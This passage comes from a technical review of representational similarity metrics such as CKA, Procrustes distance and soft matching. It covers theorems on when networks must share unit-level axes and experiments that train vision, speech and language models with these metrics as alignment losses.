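The theorem depends less on task difficulty than the name "contravariance" suggests. Being "used" is a weak condition that many units in a network with random weights would meet. If two networks were weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, they would have to match on all their used units, even if they had learned an easy task or nothing at all. But an easy task gives no reason to expect that weak alignment.

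### How alignment spreads back from the last layer

A second theorem is meant to supply that reason. It assumes only that two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer being compared. Each preactivation there is a weighted sum of activation functions applied to the layer before. With rare exceptions, a function can be written as such a sum in only one way, apart from the order and scale of the terms. So if both networks compute the same functions at the last layer, up to an affine map, their units one layer earlier must match. Matching units are also weakly aligned, so the same step applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input. The networks can differ in depth and width, provided their layers can be paired up.

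Besides requiring that units be used, this theorem requires each layer to be minimal, meaning roughly that its units compute distinguishable functions with no redundancy among them. It also excludes certain exceptional weights. For example, two networks could each contain a block of layers that returns its input unchanged, but at different depths. *Contravariance Theory* proves that in minimal networks the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. But training doesn't pick weights uniformly from that space, so it could in principle favor the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think that it does, but leave the question open.

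If real networks met these conditions, agreement at the output would force units to agree throughout the network, without any alignment loss. But solving the same task doesn't guarantee weak alignment even at the output. Two classifiers can label every photograph correctly and still give the wrong labels quite different scores that no affine map relates. The theorem assumes that the networks agree on those scores too.

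### Approximate agreement

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so both theorems have approximate versions. For two adjacent layers, the bound becomes

aligned fraction ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ measures the size of B's weights between them. "Aligned" now means that two units match to a chosen accuracy θ. The constant κ depends on θ and on which networks are considered. In the example with 384 required units out of 512, if (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)²/κ² is 100, the guaranteed fraction falls from 0.75 to 284/512, or about 0.55. The guaranteed fraction reaches zero when that term is 384.

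*Contravariance Theory* proves that κ is greater than zero if the weights are bounded, but doesn't calculate it for any architecture. The theorem therefore shows that units must eventually match as the errors shrink, but a designer can't use it to determine whether an R² of 0.95 or 0.999 is close enough.

The approximate version of the last-layer theorem has a similar gap. If e is the mismatch at the last layer, and L is the most by which a mismatch can grow when traced back through one layer, then k layers back

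aligned fraction ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

This assumes that L is the same for every layer and that no layer erases differences in its input. For a layer of 512 units with e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and L = 2, the bound guarantees that 87.5 percent of the units match three layers back. It guarantees 50 percent four layers back and nothing five layers back. These values are only an illustration, but whenever L is greater than 1, the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of layers back.

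### Evidence for privileged axes in brains and networks

If the theorems describe real networks, networks trained on hard tasks should have privileged axes. In their earlier experiments, Khosla and Williams found such axes in pairs of image classifiers. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues looked for them in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

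Their test pairs each unit of a target system with the source unit that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively, then measures each pair's correlation on new stimuli. They repeat the test while gradually rotating the source's activity, as Khosla and Williams did.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 language models from six families. They first compared the small model Pythia-160M with the others, using 627 sentences. The average correlation between paired units fell from 0.27 on the original axes to 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop of 0.021 was small but occurred in all 12 pairs.

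They then paired the models' units with voxels in the brains of people who had read the same sentences. Rotation again lowered the average correlation for every model, from 0.065 to 0.054 overall in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Single units also tracked features such as grammatical correctness and the emotional tone of words better before rotation than after.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that maximized the score. It still scored higher than the original axes for every model on every comparison, usually by a wide margin, so they call the original axes "partially canonical". In the sensory brain areas and convolutional networks that Khosla and colleagues studied, the original axes were much closer to the best rotation.

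Most of the effect in language models comes from training. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models, at five sizes, that differed in random seed and data order. Before training, the original axes beat rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which could be chance. After 143,000 steps, the advantage was 0.014, and the largest increase came after about step 30,000. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained some networks towards a reference's axes and others away from them. The networks trained towards the axes classified images better, which suggests that axes also affect performance.

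These results fit the idea that learning a task creates privileged axes, but they don't confirm the theorems. De Varda and colleagues measured the residual stream, which has no activation function acting on its units one by one. For transformers, *Contravariance Theory* derives strong alignment inside the attention and MLP blocks (an MLP block is a short feedforward network within each layer) but only weak alignment in the residual stream. It uses this difference to explain why earlier researchers had failed to find privileged axes in vision transformers. The residual streams of the language models still have privileged axes, though weak ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. If so, axes can recur across networks for reasons other than the difficulty of the task.

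### A harder test: copies of AlexNet

The simulated population that Thobani and colleagues built is a more direct test, because all its members had learned the same demanding task. If the members' units had matched one to one, soft matching should have predicted one member from another about as well as ridge regression did, but it was less accurate. Part of the difference may be due to the noise the researchers added, which regression can average out over many units.

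The drop in linear similarity after each activation function, part of the "zippering" pattern, is harder to explain in this way. *Contravariance Theory* takes the drop as a sign that the task uses the units' nonlinearities. It proposes that information the copies share lies along shared axes, while variation specific to one seed lies along other axes until the next layer removes it. But softplus changes matching units in the same way, so if all the units had matched before the activation function, they would also have matched after it, and similarity would not have dropped. The pattern is therefore consistent with partial strong alignment, but not with the complete strong alignment in the exact theorem.

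Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, doubt that capable systems converge on a single solution. They expect two systems to share a representation only where they face the same constraints, such as similar senses, goals and resources. Most conventionally trained image networks, for example, rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Better performance doesn't necessarily make a network more similar to the brain. Networks that differ only in depth or random starting weights also show systematic differences.

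This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare two solutions to the same task, but it limits their use when the reference is a brain. A mouse's visual cortex didn't evolve to sort photographs into a thousand categories, so a network that does this well is solving a different task.

### What the theorems leave open for an alignment loss

Suppose a designer trains a network on a hard task with a linear predictivity loss. On the contravariance view, this loose target should be enough, because the task will constrain what the loss leaves open. Whether the theorems support this depends on where the loss applies, how many spare units the network has, and how close to perfect the score gets.

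A loss at a single layer isn't enough for the exact theorem to apply, because nothing makes the next layer weakly aligned with the reference. The network with the rotated pair of units, for example, scores perfectly at its layer, but its later layers can learn the task from the rotated units without matching the reference.

The same theorem suggests applying the loose loss at two adjacent layers as a remedy. Comparing the networks just before and just after one activation function would also be enough, since this is the special case in which the next layer passes on each unit's activity unchanged. If both layers were exactly weakly aligned, every used unit would have a partner, as it would under a strict metric, even though neither loss penalizes rotation.

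The guarantee is weaker for wide networks. If the task requires 384 used units and the layer has 4,096, the theorem guarantees partners for only 9 percent of the layer's units. Yamins and Nayebi expect this fraction to be moderate or high in practice, partly because large language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units do useful work. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because m(ε) is the fewest units with which any network could reach a given loss, and a wider network may do better just because it is easier to train. As *Contravariance Theory* acknowledges, measuring the fraction would take experiments such as removing units or retraining narrower networks.

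Spare units also allow a kind of gaming that the theorems exclude by assumption. A wide network could reproduce the reference's activity in 512 of its units, which would make linear predictivity perfect, and solve the task with the rest. If the later layers ignored those 512 units, their outgoing weights would be zero and they wouldn't count as used, so the network would contain the reference's representation without relying on it.

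Even with losses at two layers, a network can score just below perfect while lacking some of the reference's units. Suppose that one of the reference's units has a negative preactivation for only 1 percent of the stimuli, and only slightly negative for those. The unit counts as used, so exact weak alignment would guarantee a matching unit in the trained network. But replacing the unit's ReLU with a linear function would barely change the next layer or lower R², so reproducing the ReLU's kink would do little to improve the loss. A CKA loss has a further problem, because CKA guarantees a small Procrustes error only when it is extremely close to 1.

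The theorems also assume that both networks have already solved the task, but designers often add an alignment loss to help a network learn it. The language models that Han repaired using CKA alone still predicted text very badly, so they were not among the few solutions to a hard task that the contravariance principle describes.

When the objective includes a task loss, a hard task can still reduce gaming of the metric, because it rules out representations that score well but can't support good performance. How many it rules out depends on the task. Yamins and Nayebi suggest developing standard scales of task difficulty, perhaps based on the number of used units a task requires. Without such a scale, a designer can't tell in advance whether a task is hard enough to make a loose metric safe.

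## What happened when networks were trained against these metrics

A clean test of the effect of a metric's strictness would train copies of one network on the same task with the same reference, changing only the metric in the alignment loss. It would also include copies trained without an alignment loss and evaluate the results with measures that the loss didn't reward. None of the experiments so far does all of this, but several do part of it.

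### Linear losses and brain recordings

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) measured how well more than 600 vision models predict eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. Training the models on more images improved the predictions only up to a point, so the researchers also trained on the recordings. They fitted a linear map from a vision transformer's features to each subject's responses, froze the map, and then adjusted the network to reduce the prediction error. They alternated batches of brain data with batches from ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, so that the network kept training on object recognition.

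Freezing the map makes this loss stricter than ordinary linear predictivity. A refitted map could undo a rotation of the network's features, but a frozen map can't, so most rotations raise the loss. The features can change without affecting the loss only in directions that have zero weight in the map.

Training on one dataset raised the average predictivity across all eight, except when that dataset was a noisy EEG one, which lowered the average slightly. The gains grew with the number of recorded responses. Predictivity also fell when Gokce and colleagues shuffled the recordings so that images no longer matched the responses they had evoked. The gains therefore depended on real correspondences between images and brain activity, and they weren't limited to the noise in one set of recordings. But the researchers measured them with linear predictivity again, so a network could have improved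 on all eight datasets while still differing from the brain in ways that a linear map hides. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, even though the training objective included it.

### CKA and RSA losses

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks with a CKA loss to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area that monkeys use to recognize objects. The networks behaved more like people and became more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The loss didn't directly reward either improvement.

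In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) used CKA to help networks that normally fail at a task. One was a 50-layer fully connected network, which quickly overfits when trained on ImageNet. As a reference, they used ResNet-18, a convolutional network that does well on ImageNet. They summed 1 − CKA over many pairs of layers, one from each network, and added the total to the task loss.

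Without the reference, the deep network's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label was among its five best guesses) was 1.65 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 7.50 percent with a trained ResNet-18 as the reference, and to 13.10 percent with an untrained one. The untrained ResNet-18 itself scored only 0.24 percent, so the deep network can't have learned the categories from it.

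Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that the loss transfers a bias built into the reference's architecture. Another of their experiments makes that bias harder to identify. They fed the untrained reference random noise while the deep network received photographs, so the reference's table of inner products was unrelated to which photographs were alike. The loss still prevented the immediate overfitting, but accuracy was lower than when both networks received photographs. Most of the benefit also remained when they removed the reference after only 150 training steps. The loss may therefore have worked mainly by moving the weights to a better starting point. Training the network to match random tables that didn't come from a ResNet would show whether the reference's architecture matters.

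Untrained references weren't always better than trained ones. A shallower, wider fully connected network went from 34.1 to 43.0 percent with a trained reference and to 39.5 percent with an untrained one. A deep convolutional network without skip connections went from 70.0 to 78.9 percent with a trained reference but fell to 68.2 percent with an untrained one.

Subramaniam and colleagues also repeated the deep-network experiment with RSA, using cosine distance and Pearson correlation. Accuracy was 11.0 percent with the trained reference and 11.7 percent with the untrained one. RSA did better than CKA with the trained reference and worse with the untrained one, so the experiment doesn't show that either is the better loss. Nor did a higher similarity score reliably mean better performance. A recurrent language model matched an untrained transformer more quickly than a trained one, but ended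 with a perplexity of 59.6 instead of 40.0. (Lower is better, and without a reference it was 69.2.)

There is some evidence that the deep network took on more than a general resistance to overfitting. Subramaniam and colleagues trained one copy to match a ResNet-18 and another to match a vision transformer, then compared the two copies' mistakes. They used error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

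Two networks agree on an image here if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on 82 percent of images. Observed agreement of 91 percent would then give a κ of 0.5. The two copies had about the same κ with each other as the two references had. This suggests that each copy acquired something specific to its reference, but it doesn't show which features the copy and its reference shared.

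In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a case in which CKA worked better than other ways of matching features. They trained a ResNet-50, which classified photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, to match the features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise.

| Added loss | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
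|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 15.9 |
| Squared difference between features | 86.7 | 16.4 |
| Matching attention maps | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| Matching relations between images | 86.2 | 16.4 |
| CKA | 87.3 | 18.8 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the result to CKA's invariance to rotation and scaling, which means the trained network's axes don't have to match the other network's. The other losses in the table make this explanation doubtful. Matching relations between images also ignores rotation, but it did no better than the squared difference. The squared difference may not be a strict loss either. The two networks have different widths, and researchers usually handle that with a learned projection, which makes the loss closer to linear predictivity than to unit-by-unit matching.

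The form of the loss might also explain the result. Xu and colleagues minimized log(1 − CKA), which has a much steeper gradient than 1 − CKA when the match is already close. In the earlier 100-unit example, a network that lacked 99 small components had a CKA of 0.99. Recovering one of them lowers 1 − CKA by about 0.0001 but lowers log(1 − CKA) by about 0.01. The logarithm therefore partly offsets CKA's low sensitivity to small components, but it doesn't change which transformations CKA ignores.

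The comparison used a single layer, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs. The advantage also largely disappeared on the full ImageNet dataset. Ordinary accuracy was 75.7 percent with the CKA loss and 75.9 percent without it, and the loss lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 45.9 to 43.6 percent.

### CKA against Procrustes in language models

Bhattarai and colleagues come closest to comparing losses that differ only in strictness. They argue formally for Procrustes, test the argument on artificial data, and then train language models with both metrics.

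The formal argument against CKA is weaker than it looks. It starts with two networks that have the same table of inner products, K. It then replaces the reference's table with

K̃ = (1 − ε)K + εJ

where J is a table of ones and ε is between 0 and 1. Bhattarai and colleagues prove that the CKA loss is at most ε, even though the inner products have changed.

Adding εJ amounts to giving every stimulus the same extra activity. Suppose a reference has one unit that responds to two stimuli with 1 and −1. With ε = 0.5, the new representation has two units, which respond to the stimuli with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The two response vectors were opposite and are now perpendicular. But the second unit is constant, so centering removes it and leaves 0.71 and −0.71, a smaller copy of the original. Standard CKA is therefore exactly 1, and so is NBS, the normalized form of Procrustes.

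The theorem uses a CKA formula without the centering step. Its counterexample shows only that CKA ignores a constant offset and overall scale, as any centered and normalized metric does. The proof also contains a small error, since the distance between the two tables is proportional to ε, not √ε. Cloos and colleagues make a better argument against CKA, which is that its score barely changes when small components are lost.

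For the synthetic test, Bhattarai and colleagues generated 22,026 random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, where almost all pairs were nearly perpendicular, with inner products between −0.2 and 0.2. They compressed the vectors to 500 dimensions with a random projection, then adjusted the compressed vectors directly by gradient descent, in batches of 256, to match the originals. Afterward, they estimated how many vectors they could select without any two having a similarity above 0.2.

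Procrustes and a loss based on the difference between the two tables of inner products preserved the largest number of nearly perpendicular vectors. With CKA, that number fell substantially even though the CKA loss was close to zero. A learned linear projection also did badly, with noisy results. The pattern was similar when the 500-dimensional vectors started out random.

This is a less clear case of gaming than it looks, because the near-zero CKA loss can only describe single batches. The original vectors spread their variance almost evenly over 1,000 directions, so no 500-dimensional copy can reach a CKA above about 0.71 (the square root of 500/1,000) on the whole set. But a batch of 256 vectors fits in 500 dimensions, so the loss could be near zero on each batch while vectors in different batches moved closer together.

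Vector length could also explain the difference. The two losses that did well fix the lengths of the vectors, while the two that did badly leave overall scale free. Longer vectors have larger inner products, so unless the researchers rescaled the vectors before counting, growth in length alone could push many pairs over the limit. Repeating the test with NBS, which also ignores scale, would distinguish between the two explanations.

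The main experiments used BERT, a language model from Google. The reference was the large version, already trained on each task, and the trained network was a smaller version with half its layers removed. CoLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and scores guessing at 0. RTE tests whether one passage implies another, and scores guessing at about 50. When Bhattarai and colleagues matched all layers, the stricter loss had the higher score on both tasks:

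| Loss | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | 46.5 | 61.0 |
| CKA | 50.2 | 63.0 |
| Procrustes | 56.0 | 68.2 |

Only the Procrustes row comes from the paper's own training runs. The other two rows come from an earlier paper by Sayantan Dasgupta and Trevor Cohn, so differences in training setup could explain part of the gap.

A second experiment is a fairer comparison because Bhattarai and colleagues trained every version themselves and matched a single layer. They combined the similarity loss with the correct labels, the reference's output probabilities, or both. The third task, MRPC, is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

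| Training signal | CoLA | RTE | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.02 | 61.73 | 81.6 |
| Labels and outputs | 51.52 | 63.89 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and CKA | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and Procrustes | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 |
| Outputs and CKA | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 |
| Outputs and Procrustes | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 |

With labels, Procrustes is still ahead of CKA, but by about 3 points on CoLA instead of 6, and by 1 point on RTE instead of 5. The RTE gap is three of the task's 277 validation examples. The significance tests compared each model with ordinary training on labels, so they don't establish that Procrustes beats CKA. Without labels, CKA is ahead on all three tasks, which a general advantage for strict losses wouldn't explain.

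When the similarity loss was the only training signal, training with either metric failed on CoLA. On RTE, training with Procrustes gave a score of 56.3, and training with CKA gave 47.3. A loss on internal activity doesn't train the final classifier, which turns that activity into an answer, so neither metric's strictness explains the failure.

The gaps were much smaller in a larger experiment on following instructions. Bhattarai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, a language model from Meta, to match the last layer of the 13-billion-parameter version. They scored its answers by their word overlap with reference answers on three sets of instructions. Training with CKA gave scores of 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30, and training with Procrustes gave 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33. Published results for training on the larger model's outputs alone were about 10.8, 15.5 and 7.3. Using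 either similarity loss therefore seems to have mattered more than which one was used, at least on the last two sets. Bhattarai and colleagues call Procrustes's advantage over CKA statistically significant, but they varied the random seed when generating answers, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they trained the model again.

### When an orthogonal map doesn't train

A recent speech-recognition experiment favors CKA. *CAFE* (Liu, Moratelli and colleagues, 2026) compressed a model with 600 million parameters into one with 254 million, and compared three losses for matching the large model's internal activity in otherwise identical training runs. One was CKA, and the other two were versions of a loss close to Procrustes distance. This loss maps the small model's 640 units into the large model's 1,024 dimensions without changing lengths or angles, then penalizes the squared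 difference. Only one version first normalized the activity at each moment of the recording.

The CKA loss fell to about a quarter of its starting value, but both orthogonal losses stopped falling soon after training began. The small model's width alone doesn't explain these stalls, because 640 dimensions can hold about 99 percent of the variance in the large model's activity. A weak gradient can't explain both stalls either, because the orthogonal loss without normalization also stalled, with a gradient about 200 times larger than that of the normalized version.

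Liu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing each loss's gradient with the gradient of the speech-recognition loss. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.09 for CKA and close to zero for the orthogonal losses. A small gradient step on the CKA loss therefore tended to reduce the speech-recognition loss slightly, while a small step on either orthogonal loss barely changed it.

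This seems to support the worry that strict losses are hard to learn, but the loss differs from Procrustes distance, which always uses the best rotation for the current activity. Here, gradient descent had to learn the orthogonal map while the small model was also changing, so with a poor map the loss could penalize activity that a better map would have matched well. This way of imposing a strict match failed, but we can't tell from these runs whether exact Procrustes would have failed too.

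### Raising and lowering soft matching

Srivastava and colleagues used a loss based on soft matching to train networks towards or away from a reference network's axes. Every network learned to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The added loss raised the soft matching score between one layer and the same layer of the reference network in half of the networks, and lowered it in the other half.

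Of the 180 networks, 100 used the AlexNet architecture and 80 used MyrtleCNN, a smaller convolutional architecture. The reported statistics imply ten networks per condition for each layer tested. At every layer, networks trained to raise the score classified images more accurately than those trained to lower it, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000 for each layer.

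Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that shared axes help networks perform their task. But they report no networks trained without the loss, so raising the score might have improved accuracy, or lowering it might have reduced accuracy. Raising the score could even have reduced accuracy slightly, as long as lowering it reduced accuracy more.

The result also can't separate the effect of the axes from the effect of the geometry. Two networks whose units match closely must also have similar distances between stimuli, so training a network to lower its soft matching score can change those distances as well as the tuning of its units. Isolating the effect of the axes would require changing the soft matching score while holding Procrustes distance constant.

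### Evidence of gaming

The clearest cases of gaming come from training with a similarity loss but no task loss, which can produce a high score without the structure or abilities the designer wanted. In the synthetic test, CKA was nearly perfect within batches, but many of the vectors were no longer nearly perpendicular. Han's repaired language models reached a CKA close to 1 but still predicted text very badly.

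The evidence is mixed for networks trained on a task loss as well as a similarity metric. In the EEG experiment described earlier, adding a CKA term to the loss raised CKA within training batches but did not improve agreement on held-out data, although the decoder was barely above chance to begin with. In contrast, training networks to match the monkey recordings also made the networks behave more like people, which is difficult to explain if they had only found a shortcut to a high CKA.

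A rise in similarity during training may also have little to do with the alignment loss. In the speech-recognition experiment, CKA between the two models began at 0.49 and ended between 0.83 and 0.87 with all three losses, including the two that had stalled. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning the task raised the similarity in the runs with the orthogonal losses. This fits the view that the choice of metric matters less when the task is demanding. However, the small model was a pruned copy of the large one, which may have made it likely to return to a similar solution.

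None of these experiments shows whether a stricter loss prevents gaming in a working network. Testing this would require training one network with CKA and another with Procrustes, then comparing both with the reference network on measures that neither loss rewarded. The BERT experiment included such a pair, but measured only their task performance.

### Evidence of over-constraint

The clearest drops in accuracy came from training with permissive metrics, which ignore more changes to a representation than strict ones do. We would expect the opposite if strict metrics over-constrained networks.

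Liu and colleagues added CKA to their speech model's full training recipe, which already included the correct transcripts and the large model's outputs. The share of words the model got wrong fell from 7.24 to 6.83 percent across nine non-English test sets, but rose from 9.85 to 11.25 percent across seven English ones. The orthogonal loss had little effect, with error rates of 7.22 percent on the non-English sets and 10.18 percent on the English sets.

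Leaving English recordings out of the CKA loss didn't help, because all the languages shared the same weights. Liu and colleagues then kept the metric but changed where the loss acted. They added small modules that only non-English speech passed through, and let the CKA loss update only those modules. The average error over the two groups of tests fell to 8.02 percent, compared with 8.55 without any similarity loss and 8.51 with the same modules but no CKA loss. The English errors therefore came from applying the loss to shared weights and had little to do with CKA's invariance class.

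In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li (2025) found a smaller drop in accuracy with an even more permissive loss. They trained a small vision transformer to imitate a larger one on ImageNet. The small model reached 76.99 percent accuracy when trained on the larger model's outputs alone, and 76.72 percent when the loss also matched the models' last layers through a learned projection. The small model has 192 channels and the large one has 384, and they found that the large model's late layers spread information across all of its channels. If the variance were spread evenly, a linear map from 192 channels could account for at most half of it, and the loss would keep pushing the small model toward a target it couldn't reach.

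This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the differences are small and reported without any measure of variation between runs. With a second loss, which compared the spatial frequencies in the two models' activity, halving the weight of the loss lowered accuracy from 76.83 to 76.48 percent. Tian and colleagues conclude that the loss pushes the small model in the wrong direction, but random variation could produce the same pattern.

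In the few experiments so far, strict losses have done better than the over-constraint argument predicts. Adding a Procrustes loss to training on labels and outputs raised BERT's scores on all three tasks. The stalled orthogonal loss raised errors slightly in English, but it barely changed the match it was meant to improve, so it is a poor test of how much a close match would hurt performance. Soft matching is the metric most likely to force a network to copy accidental features of its reference, and nobody has yet compared networks trained to raise their soft-matching score with networks trained on the task alone.

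## Whether stricter metrics are better at telling networks apart

Few researchers have trained networks against strict metrics, but several groups have tested how well metrics distinguish existing networks. Their results are indirect evidence about whether networks can game a metric during training. Suppose two networks both score 0.95 against a reference, but only one shares the structure the designer wanted. An alignment loss based on that metric would be the same for both, so it would not steer gradient descent toward the network with that structure.

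This inference has limits. If two different networks both score 0.6, training may still move each of them towards the reference, so ties matter most near the top of the scale. A metric can also separate networks by a feature that has nothing to do with how they solve the task. Nobody trained the networks in these tests to score well on the metric, so the results don't cover the unusual solutions that optimizing for it can produce.

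### Separating families of vision models

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared four metrics on 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models into six families: convolutional networks trained with labels, convolutional networks trained without labels, vision transformers trained with labels, vision transformers trained without labels, and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. They reasoned that a good metric should give higher scores to two models from the same family than to two from different families.

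Their main measure of separation was d-prime:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between) / 2)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarity scores, computed separately for pairs within a family and pairs from different families. If same-family pairs average 0.8, cross-family pairs average 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3. They also used the silhouette score and the AUC, which is the probability that a random same-family pair scores higher than a random cross-family pair (0.5 is chance).

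| Metric | d′ | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

Among the three metrics that fit a map between units, those with less flexible maps separated the families better, although soft matching and Procrustes had almost the same AUC. RSA doesn't fit this pattern, because it separated the families best even though it ignores most of the effect of a rotation, which soft matching penalizes.

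Wu and colleagues extended the comparison in 2026, fitting each map on some images and testing it on others. The d′ for linear predictivity hardly changed, at 2.09, so overfitting wasn't the main reason it was low. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions in both networks and ignores most linear changes to either, had even lower values, of 1.55 and 1.02.

The extension also included CKA, which had a d′ of 3.91, compared with 2.96 for Procrustes. This counts against the view that stricter metrics discriminate better, because CKA is the more permissive metric. Both ignore rotation, but CKA's score also barely falls when a network loses the reference's small components. Perhaps those components vary a lot between members of the same family, so giving them more weight makes a metric's scores noisier.

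A high d′ doesn't guarantee a useful training signal either. It measures how reliably the scores differ, not how much. Averages of 0.95 and 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.01 also give a d′ of 3, but a loss based on such a metric would fall by only 0.03 when a network moved from the wrong family to the right one, compared with 0.3 in the earlier example.

Wu and colleagues got by far the best separation, a d′ of 12.42, by combining the metrics. Their method turns each metric's scores into a graph linking similar models, then repeatedly strengthens the links that several metrics share. Part of the gain may come from this strengthening, which pulls neighboring models together, rather than from extra information. The combined score also depends on the whole collection of models, so it can't directly replace a score comparing one trained network with one reference.

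The biggest weakness of the comparison is its assumption that models from the same family should cluster together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rests on human intuition, and that models from different families may in fact converge on similar representations. Their later results suggest that this happens. When they grouped models by the combined score, models trained without labels clustered together whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. A metric that correctly scored such models as similar would therefore rate worse in the comparison.

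One alternative is to create networks with known differences. The *ReSi* benchmark does this by training some networks on correct labels and others on partly or wholly random ones. It also adds artificial clues to the training images that reveal the label with varying reliability, and tests whether a metric can identify which networks learned to use them.

Another approach is to compare brain areas, whose differences are better established than those between model families. Wu and colleagues compared scans of ten visual regions in four people, and again found that RSA, CKA and soft matching separated regions better than linear predictivity. Thobani and colleagues, in their work on inter-animal transforms, had found the opposite when they compared soft matching with ridge regression. The regression method may explain the conflict. Wu and colleagues fitted theirs without a penalty, using at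 most 1,000 images and many voxels, which tends to produce poor predictions.

Gokce and colleagues found that the effects of model size and training data on brain similarity also appeared with RSA and CKA. The differences were clearer with a more flexible comparison, in which they first fitted a linear map from the model to the brain responses and then computed RSA or CKA on the map's predictions. However, they didn't choose new layers for these metrics, which may have put RSA and CKA without the map at a disadvantage.

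### Recovering a known model from simulated choices

In a model-recovery study, researchers generate data from a known model and check whether their method identifies it, which avoids the problem of uncertain families. Avitan and Golan (2025) did this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* with the THINGS odd-one-out dataset, which contains 4.7 million choices by people who picked which of three photographed objects least belonged.

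Avitan and Golan started with 20 vision networks. For each one, they took the final representation X of the dataset's 1,854 photographs, multiplied it by a fitted matrix W, and computed a table of inner products:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

The probability of choosing photograph a from a, b and c is then

P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / (exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T))

The more alike b and c are, the more likely a is to be the odd one out. T controls how random the choices are. If the similarity S is 2 for b and c, 1 for a and b, and 0 for a and c, the model chooses a about 67 percent of the time when T = 1. People agree with the majority choice about 68 percent of the time. Avitan and Golan set T so that each network's choices were equally variable.

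They first fitted every network to the human choices. Then they used one network at a time to generate artificial choices, refitted all 20 networks from scratch to those choices, and tested their predictions on new photographs. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The rate was still below 50 percent with 100,000 choices, and it levelled off below 80 percent even with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the rate levelled off near 70 percent.

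The mistakes followed a pattern. One network, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, was repeatedly the best predictor of choices that other networks generated. For four of the 20 networks, on average, more than one competitor predicted the network's choices better than the network itself did.

The number of fitted weights doesn't seem to explain the errors, even though networks with more units have a larger W. Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 largest principal components, which gave them all the same number of weights. They then ran a regression analysis, in which two properties of the networks stood out as predictors of the errors.

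One factor that made a network harder to recover was a large change in its geometry, meaning the distances between its responses to the photographs, when it was fitted to human choices. The fit moved all 20 networks towards the same human pattern, which removed some of what made each one distinctive. The fitting procedure also penalizes W for departing from a simple overall scaling, which probably explains why a network could lose to a competitor on its own choices. A network that starts far from the human pattern needs a larger, more heavily penalized change to get back to it than a competitor that starts nearby.

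The other was effective dimensionality, which Schaeffer and colleagues had linked to high regression scores. Networks whose fitted activity was spread over more directions were harder to identify as the source.

For the map, Avitan and Golan tried a full matrix, a matrix with only ten output dimensions, a separate weight for each unit, and no fitting at all. Recovery became more accurate as the map became less flexible, but the networks became markedly worse at predicting the human choices. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the best accuracy that human variability allows, and no single network was significantly better than all the others.

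These simulations favored strict comparisons because whenever Avitan and Golan restricted the map for the candidates, they also restricted it for the network that generated the choices. The simulations therefore never tested whether a strict comparison can identify a network whose representation has been stretched, the kind of difference that advocates of looser metrics worry about.

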